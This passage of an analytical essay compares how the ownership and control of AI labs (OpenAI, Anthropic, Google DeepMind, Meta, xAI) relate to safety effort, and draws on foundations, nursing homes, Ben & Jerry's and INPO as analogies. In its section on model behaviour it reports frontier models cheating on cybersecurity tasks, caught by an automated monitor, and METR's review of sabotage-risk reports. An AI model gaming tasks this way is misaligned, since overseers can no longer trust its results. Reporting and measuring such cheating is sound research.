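Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. That may be why so few supported the audit committee proposal, since audit committees already have a lot to do. The proposals that won the most support concerned training data and emissions, so the votes are weak evidence of whether investors would back delaying a dangerous model. They are still discouraging for Hart and Zingales's idea that companies would behave better if shareholders voted on major policy questions.

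### xAI: from public benefit to Musk's control

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Fan and Nguyen attribute its unusual structure to concerns about AI safety. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report.

xAI gave up that status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. Musk was then in his legal fight with OpenAI over its own public mission. xAI also raised $6 billion that month. Its investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but nobody has reported that they asked for the change.

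xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both companies in each deal. In June, SpaceX went public, selling $75 billion of stock at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). It was the largest American IPO until Anthropic's.

SpaceX's public shareholders have even less power than Meta's. Musk's Class B shares elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, and only a vote of that class can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Fortune quotes a letter from the overseers of several investment funds, who pointed out that he can't be fired unless he votes for his own removal.

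### Safety at xAI

The most serious known harm involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around the start of 2026, people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX's warning to investors about modes designed to be "less reserved". OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the company had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. That was about 0.03% of SpaceX's value when it listed, so even such public harm gave shareholders little financial reason to object.

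Encode AI, an advocacy group, describes a letter in which former OpenAI staff and others warned investors of "unpriced risks" at xAI. Investors still bought the stock, but the listing required SpaceX to disclose some of these risks, which a private company could have kept to itself.

Former employees describe a poor safety culture at xAI. One, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, says there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said some people had left in a reorganisation to make the company faster. The former employee was probably exaggerating, since xAI had published a safety policy and a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, was in charge of research and safety. But Ba left in February 2026, and by then half of the 12 founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026).

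Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present the issues to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He now runs a think tank focused on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). If a court accepts his account, it would be strong evidence of the retaliation that the NRC warns against, at a time when xAI had no public shareholders.

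New Mexico has since sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company ignored staff warnings about sexual images of children. Shavell's model implies that making Musk personally liable would give him a reason to be cautious that does not depend on his conscience.

xAI was also late with its safety documents. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took until August. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which also followed in August. The record is not uniformly bad. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports improvements in the version that SpaceX launched in September.

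### One person's aims, and the next person's

There is no public record of Page, Brin, Zuckerberg or Musk using voting control to impose a long and costly delay for safety. They may have done so privately, and Google's early caution about chatbots shows that a company under founder control can hold back. But Google became less cautious when a competitor appeared, even though outside shareholders had gained no new votes.

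A founder's stated concern about AI is a poor guide to what the founder will do with control. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He incorporated xAI that same month. His voting control meant he could have run it as the most cautious lab in the world without fear of dismissal, but it also protected him when former staff said he was doing the opposite.

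Investors have reasons to accept such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures cover only returns, and the share structure may not explain the difference, since founders with the best prospects may be able to demand more votes.

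Control can also outlast the person whom investors trusted with it. Anthropic's Class F share lapses when too few founders remain, but SpaceX's Class B shares have no such limit on their right to choose directors. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), objected that Class B would elect 51% of the board as long as a single Class B share existed. Unless other terms converted that share first, its owner could choose most of SpaceX's directors with a stake worth $135 at the listing price.

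## Comparing safety effort across the labs

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to make their companies more careful than investors alone might want. The founders who control Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI face no such check. If that difference matters, we would expect the two groups of labs to put different amounts of effort into safety. Outsiders can measure only part of that effort, because the labs choose most of what they publish.

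### What the labs disclose

The most direct measures would be the shares of staff and computing power that a lab devotes to safety, but no lab regularly publishes either. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, sent a survey to nine companies in April 2026, and five replied. When asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams without giving their size. Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI is more specific than anything in the survey. For computing power, the best-known figure is still OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, which doesn't show how much the company actually used.

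Labs don't routinely publish how many days they test a model before release, either. The survey asked for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had received. Only two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks" over the options for more than three or five weeks. OpenAI also said its own staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished. That matters because models can do harm before release, as happened in the July attack on Hugging Face.

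The timing of safety reports is easier to check, because anyone can compare a report's date with the model's release date. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks late. Completeness is harder to judge. Google told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

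The labs' descriptions of their own progress are nearly useless for ranking them, because a lab that promises less can finish sooner. Google said it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress.

Published safety research is the only measure of safety effort that outsiders can count for every lab. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of papers relevant to extreme risks, and the institute extended it to May 2026. For 2023 onwards, it includes 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from xAI. The count gives minor and major papers equal weight. It also excludes work that labs keep secret, so it measures openness as well as effort.

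### The AI Safety Index

The institute combines these measures with many others. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

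No company did better than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32) and xAI (0.65). Because the institute rounds down, the letter grades make some gaps between companies look larger than they are and others smaller. OpenAI got a C, the same as Google DeepMind, but was only 0.02 short of a C+.

In governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is the company's legal structure. Because Anthropic gets credit for having a trust whether or not the trust has changed anything, the grades can't show that good governance produces safety.

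The overall scores have the same problem to a small degree. If we convert the published letter grades to numbers and leave out governance, Anthropic gets about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. The order stays the same, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks by about a quarter.

A more serious weakness is that the experts graded documents. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say, that it struggles to tell poor practice from poor transparency, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. The experts also knew which company they were grading, so a lab's reputation could have influenced them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

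The institute's own views also affect its scores. One indicator rewards companies for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which backed Musk's attempt in court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. There are seven experts and dozens of indicators, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, though it could affect the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

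A single grade also combines very different kinds of conduct. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the top-ranked company also faces questions about whether the US military used its technology in an attack that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. Someone who cares mostly about military use might rank the labs quite differently from someone focused on published safety tests.

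This edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's listing and the training delay Anthropic announced afterwards.

### How the models behave

Testing the models avoids relying on what companies write about themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they tried to succeed by breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

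Claude Opus 4.7 leads the OpenAI models by 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Ownership cannot explain the differences among OpenAI's own models, though chance could. Comparing labs this way therefore requires testing several models from each.

Cheating rates still depend partly on a lab's work. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute found that cheating was "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", not just by the model's ability. A lab can therefore reduce cheating if it tries. A lower rate would be evidence of skill and effort on that problem, but it would not show that an engineer can safely ask for a delay, or that OpenAI's managers would stop a suspicious test sooner than they did before the Hugging Face attack.

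METR has looked more closely at one lab, Anthropic. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR found the report far from adequate but accepted the rating in its October review. It did so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, so a careless lab with equally limited models could have received the same rating. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

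This result complicates comparing labs by their documents. Anthropic wrote one of the industry's most detailed risk reports, but METR, which had access to more of the evidence, came away less impressed. METR could criticise the report only because Anthropic had written it and let METR see unpublished material, as it had done before for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A lab that publishes nothing and gives outside reviewers no access avoids this kind of criticism.

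### What staff say, and who is free to say it

Staff can report things that testing a model would not reveal, such as how a lab treated someone who delayed a launch. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal.

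All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, signed under his own name and said he had no particular complaint about either company. The letter came out in 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed the threat to departing employees' shares. It is good evidence that some people at OpenAI were afraid to speak at the time, but poor evidence that OpenAI was less safe than labs whose employees did not sign.

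The number of employees who publicly criticize a lab depends heavily on how easy it is for them to speak. Suppose two labs each have 50 worried employees, but ten speak out at one lab and only one at the other. The second lab may look safer because its staff are more afraid to speak out.

Contracts are one reason employees stay silent. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, and Anthropic renounced such clauses in severance agreements that July. Meta still enforces one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute reports that an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book and that each breach could cost her $50,000. Her dispute is not about AI safety, but it may discourage Meta's AI researchers from speaking out.

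Share ownership can also affect how freely people criticise a lab. Staff at a listed company can usually sell their stock before speaking out. Former employees of a private company often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. A stock-market listing could therefore make it easier to criticise a lab after leaving, even if it increases the pressure on those who stay. OpenAI is now the only one of the five labs whose staff do not hold publicly traded stock.

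Since the letter, California has passed SB 53, which protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protections mainly cover people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has less protection.

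Written policies differ surprisingly little among the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute scored them on 29 criteria drawn mostly from international standards, and gave Anthropic 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish the full policy. No company got any points for checking whether people suffer retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

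The experts found that the labs' conduct often fell short of their policies. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. A Google engineer claims he lost his job for protesting against military work, which Google disputes. The institute found no reported case of retaliation at Anthropic. But Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not say that the pressure came from investors.

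People who leave for a rival may also have a reason to criticise their old employer. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. His complaint about computing power is still credible because others reported the same thing. But it would be a mistake to treat departures from OpenAI to Anthropic as neutral judgments of the two labs.

Surveying all staff would avoid much of this selection. The Future of Life Institute's suggested standard is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence includes no such survey from any of the nine companies, and the public has worse data on safety culture at every AI lab today than Boeing had on its own in 2016.

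### Ownership beside the measures

| Lab | Who chooses most of the directors | Index score | Governance grade | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust without a financial stake | 2.66 | B | 46 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | C | 28 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's controlling founders | 2.01 | C− | 40 | 5.6 |
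| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 | D+ | 9 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | F | 0 | 1.0 |

The two labs with a body meant to protect their mission have the highest scores, but five labs are too few to show that such bodies work. If these bodies had no effect and the labs were ranked at random, those two would still take the top two places one time in ten. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, and no ranking of five labs split this way could meet that standard. Adding the four other companies in the index would make the pattern look less like chance, but three of them are Chinese and the fourth is French, so they differ from the American labs in many other ways.

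Other differences between the labs are a bigger problem than chance. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, then created the trust and hired safety researchers. Their beliefs could explain both the ownership structure and the safety effort, even if the trust has never influenced anything. The labs also differ in age and size. An equation with a constant and four factors (ownership, age, size and the founders' beliefs) can usually fit any five scores perfectly, so the fit would not show which factors matter.

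Some details don't fit well with the idea that ownership is decisive. Google DeepMind, which has no special protection for its mission, has published more safety papers than OpenAI and has a slightly better whistleblowing policy. xAI was a benefit corporation until May 2024, yet the list includes no xAI safety papers from 2023 or 2024.

Following the labs over time does not solve the problem with the data now available. OpenAI had 12 papers on the list in 2024 and nine in 2025, when investors were pressing it to restructure. Google DeepMind, whose ownership did not change, went from 11 to nine. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two would put the effect of OpenAI's restructuring at one paper fewer. Anthropic went from 11 to 20, so using it as the comparison instead would put the effect at 12 fewer. The estimate depends almost entirely on which lab OpenAI is compared with. Anthropic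 was also raising a lot of money from investors.

xAI's record has a similar ambiguity. Its grade fell from a D to an F between the last two editions of the index, and SpaceX bought it in between. But those months also included the scandal over Grok's sexual images, and xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. Musk controlled the company before and after the purchase.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These four companies have very different owners. Investor pressure is unlikely to explain the retreat at Meta and Google DeepMind, because Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders can outvote other shareholders and both companies pay for AI largely from existing profits. Competition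 affects all four, and several of their policies now allow weaker precautions if rivals do not take similar ones. This suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic might have retreated even without pressure from investors, though it does not rule out that investors influenced them.

### Disclosures that would help

Researchers could learn more by comparing each lab with itself before and after a funding round, a listing or a change of directors. They would need quarterly figures on the shares of technical staff and computing power that go to safety, under a definition that all the labs accept. For each release, they would also need to know when the final version was ready, when outside testers got access, when the public got access and when the safety report appeared. A record of every delay that safety staff requested, with its length and the managers' answer, would be even more useful.

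Even with these data, researchers might have few changes of ownership or control to study. Five labs that each released ten models a year for three years would produce 150 releases. But if ownership or control changed only four times in that period, researchers would have something closer to four tests of the effect of ownership than to 150. Detailed data would at least show whether testing times fell just after those changes or had already been falling for months.

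If labs object that such figures would help their rivals, outsiders can collect the information confidentially and publish only part of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An outside group could give staff at each lab the same anonymous survey, including whether they had ever kept quiet about a safety problem and why.

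## Ownership forms that have kept a costly purpose

The trusts and foundations that oversee AI labs are too new to show whether they can hold a company to its mission when doing so is expensive. Companies in other industries have tried similar arrangements for much longer. An arrangement's age alone proves little, because a company can survive for a century without its purpose ever costing anyone money. A stricter test is whether the arrangement upheld a choice about safety or the mission that left investors worse off. OpenAI's safety committee may have passed this test by requesting two delays, but outsiders don't know what the delays cost.

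### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations, which Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) describe as self-governing bodies without owners, control several of northern Europe's largest companies. The founder gives the foundation a controlling stake, which no heir can later sell. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, holds about 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way.

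In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found in Danish data that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Low debt may help safety, since Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies that borrowed more. But foundations' charters require them to preserve the company, so stable ownership is partly a result of this requirement. A *Corrigendum* to the paper states that nine Danish foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped to pay for the research and that the researchers had full scientific freedom.

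Stability does not seem to lead to poor results at these companies. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews evidence from Europe and the United States and calls foundation ownership financially sustainable. IE University describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Those ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, and none of these findings concerns accidents or dangerous products.

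Foundations can also use their power to demand faster growth. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, its foundation decided that the board was reacting too slowly. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. Carlsberg's foundation changed its charter in 2007 so that it had to hold only most of the brewer's votes, rather than most of its stock, which helped the brewer raise money for a takeover. A foundation can overrule other shareholders, but whether it would do so for safety depends on its charter. A charter whose goal is a prosperous company gives little support for a delay that costs $5 billion.

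### Nonprofit nursing homes

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies comparing the two kinds of home, mostly American, with results from 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes, and in three, every one favoured the for-profit homes. The other 39 had less consistent results.

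When Comondore and colleagues pooled the results, nonprofit nursing homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff. Their residents also had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, which good nursing can often prevent. If 8% of residents in for-profit homes had an ulcer, about 7.3% would have one in nonprofit homes, or seven fewer per thousand. Nonprofit homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer deficiencies at inspections, but those differences could have been due to chance.

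Extra staff cost money that a for-profit owner could have kept, so this is some evidence that removing the profit motive protects care that customers cannot easily judge, as Glaeser and Shleifer predicted. Nonprofits may also attract different residents or receive donations, which could explain part of the gap. This is weaker evidence about resisting investors, because nonprofit homes have no investors and need little capital compared with an AI lab.

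### Etsy: a label without legal force

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corporation in 2012. The nonprofit B Lab gives this label to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label does not change a company's legal form, and Etsy listed on Nasdaq in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. To keep the label, Etsy would eventually have had to become a public benefit corporation.

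In May 2017, with Etsy's shares below their listing price, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of the company publicly criticized its spending. The board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy cut about a fifth of its staff over the next two months. In November, Etsy announced that it would not convert to a public benefit corporation, and so gave up its B Corp certification. By the end of the year, its share price had almost doubled.

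The hedge fund is not known to have asked Etsy to drop the label. Etsy's costs really had grown quickly, and few listed companies had ever made the conversion. Still, Etsy kept the label only until keeping it would have changed the directors' legal duties.

### Ben & Jerry's: strong powers that were hard to enforce

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had much better protection. *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000) reports that Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board. The merger agreement, an exhibit to *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), divided the powers.

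| Decision | Who had the final say |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, recipes, marketing and licensing | The board could block the chief executive to protect the brand's integrity |
| Choosing new independent directors | The sitting independent directors |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting directors |
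| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides could not agree |
| Yearly charitable payments | A formula, but after ten years Unilever could object to the foundation's work |

The board seems to have used its powers successfully for two decades. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) credits it with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients. Those choices would have cost Unilever money and passed the strict test, but the memorandum is one side's account in a lawsuit.

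In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever got around this the next year by selling the local rights to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued (Fortune, 2022). The two sides settled that December but fell out again over statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, which the directors say Unilever blocked. According to the foundation's brief, a Unilever executive told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's to fix his board, adding, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever denies censoring the company and says the chief executive later resigned voluntarily.

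In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as Magnum. The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement let the owner remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors requested it in writing. Magnum instead introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit and other eligibility rules. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever. Magnum told VermontBiz that the changes followed the merger agreement and standard corporate governance (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*).

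On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes the judge as finding that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. The independent directors could not sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, which now belongs to the owner it would be suing. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

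The weakness was in the contract from the start. In April 2000, a spokesman told Clark that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The text from that July gives two named people this right only for certain clauses, such as those on jobs, wages and a venture fund, and not for those on the social mission and the brand.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled plans to replace its charitable foundation, as Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added the directors improperly. The old foundation, which had received more than $68 million over 24 years, says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum disputes that account. Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's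 while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reports that sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter, so the dispute does not appear to have driven customers away.

### Protections that work under any owner

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. INPO shows its plant ratings to the industry's chief executives in private, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account.

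INPO's best-known success was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC closed in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO thought the owner's recovery plan did too little about senior management. Its president told the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's chair and president soon left. But peer review did not fix the problem permanently. The guards whom the NRC later described sleeping in a "ready room" worked at the same plant. Northeast Utilities was an INPO member throughout Millstone's decline.

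Nuclear companies had unusually good reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant could have led the government to close them all, and most of the companies sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by helping each other. AI labs share the first reason to some extent but compete for the same customers. METR's joint assessment of four labs was a step toward similar cooperation, though no insurer or regulator backs METR.

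Employees on the board could bring it information that managers leave out. In Germany, they fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Employee directors did not stop Volkswagen from selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, even though they held half the seats on its supervisory board and a German state held 20% of the shareholder votes. These directors may not have known about the software, but they also had jobs to protect. At an AI lab, staff with valuable stock might elect someone who wanted faster releases. A representative who was chosen by the safety staff and held no stock would have less reason to favor them.

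A lab could also protect its safety team. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, takes the Federal Reserve as a model. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on securities. By contrast, in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of its internal safety advisory group, who rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal, yet the board relied on the group to learn about risks. Caputo proposes that the board approve appointments, that members be protected against removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work.

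Salaries would be easy to fund. If 200 safety staff cost $1 million each a year, a $5 billion fund earning 4% after inflation could pay them indefinitely. That is about 2% of Anthropic's cash after its listing. But safety researchers also need computing power, which costs far more and which the company controls. Protection from dismissal would not have given OpenAI's superalignment team its chips or stopped the company from dissolving the team. Stronger protection would guarantee a safety team a share of computing power and require the board's consent to close or merge the team.

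Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow decisions and would not replace outside regulation. The proposal also rests on analogy, so there is no record yet of how such a team would fare against a determined chief executive.

### What the stronger arrangements had in common

| | Can remove executives | Own money | Own information | Outsiders who can enforce | Purpose precise enough to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
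| Danish foundations | Yes, through the board | Yes | Partly | Public authorities | Seldom |
| INPO | Only by persuasion | Members' fees | Yes, from inspections | Regulator and insurer | Mostly |
| Ben & Jerry's board | No | No | Mostly from managers | Very few | No |
| Etsy's certification | No | No | Mostly from the company | None | Partly |

The table can only suggest which features matter, because it covers so few cases, all chosen after their outcomes were known. The power to remove executives is important because managers tend to obey whoever can dismiss them. At Ben & Jerry's, the board oversaw the mission, but Unilever had authority over the person carrying it out. But the power to remove executives is not enough without staff and money, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

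It is easier to quietly cut off a board's or foundation's money or information than to remove its formal powers. Magnum had no need to abolish the old Ben & Jerry's foundation if it could stop funding it. BP's directors kept all their formal powers, but managers chose what information reached them.

Some of the best evidence of resistance comes from cases where outsiders stepped in to enforce the purpose. In 2002, the charitable trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect Hershey's home town, and the trust turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. Shareholders lost a large premium, so this case passes the strict test. Attorneys general also helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control, but hardly any outsider could sue Anthropic's trust.

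A precise purpose is easier to enforce. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever could argue for years about whether a statement on Gaza served a "historical social mission". A lab charter that gave outside testers six weeks with the final version of every frontier model before release would leave much less to argue about. But a precise rule may become outdated, so someone other than the managers it restrains would need the power to revise it.

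### When the guardians are wrong

People who cannot easily be removed may be incompetent, abuse their position or be mistaken. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), Magnum accused Anuradha Mittal, the former chair, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". She has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and no court has decided who is right. Outside enforcers can also be wrong. The attorney general who opposed Hershey's sale was running for governor, and the sale might have benefited the school for children in need that Hershey's trust existed to fund.

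This is a good reason to limit guardians' powers. A committee that can only delay a release will do less damage than one that can run the company, and a lab can launch a delayed model later. In the earlier example, a justified delay brought society a net benefit of $5 billion, and an unnecessary one would waste the same amount. Guardians would therefore do more good than harm if more than half of their delays were justified, unless a rival's release restored most of the risk.

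Fixed terms, published reasons for their decisions and independent reviews would make guardians more accountable without putting investors in charge of them. Magnum's nine-year limit would have been reasonable if the parties had agreed to it in 2000, but Magnum imposed it afterwards on the directors who were supposed to restrain the company. Controlling founders can be just as mistaken as guardians, yet they usually face no term limit.
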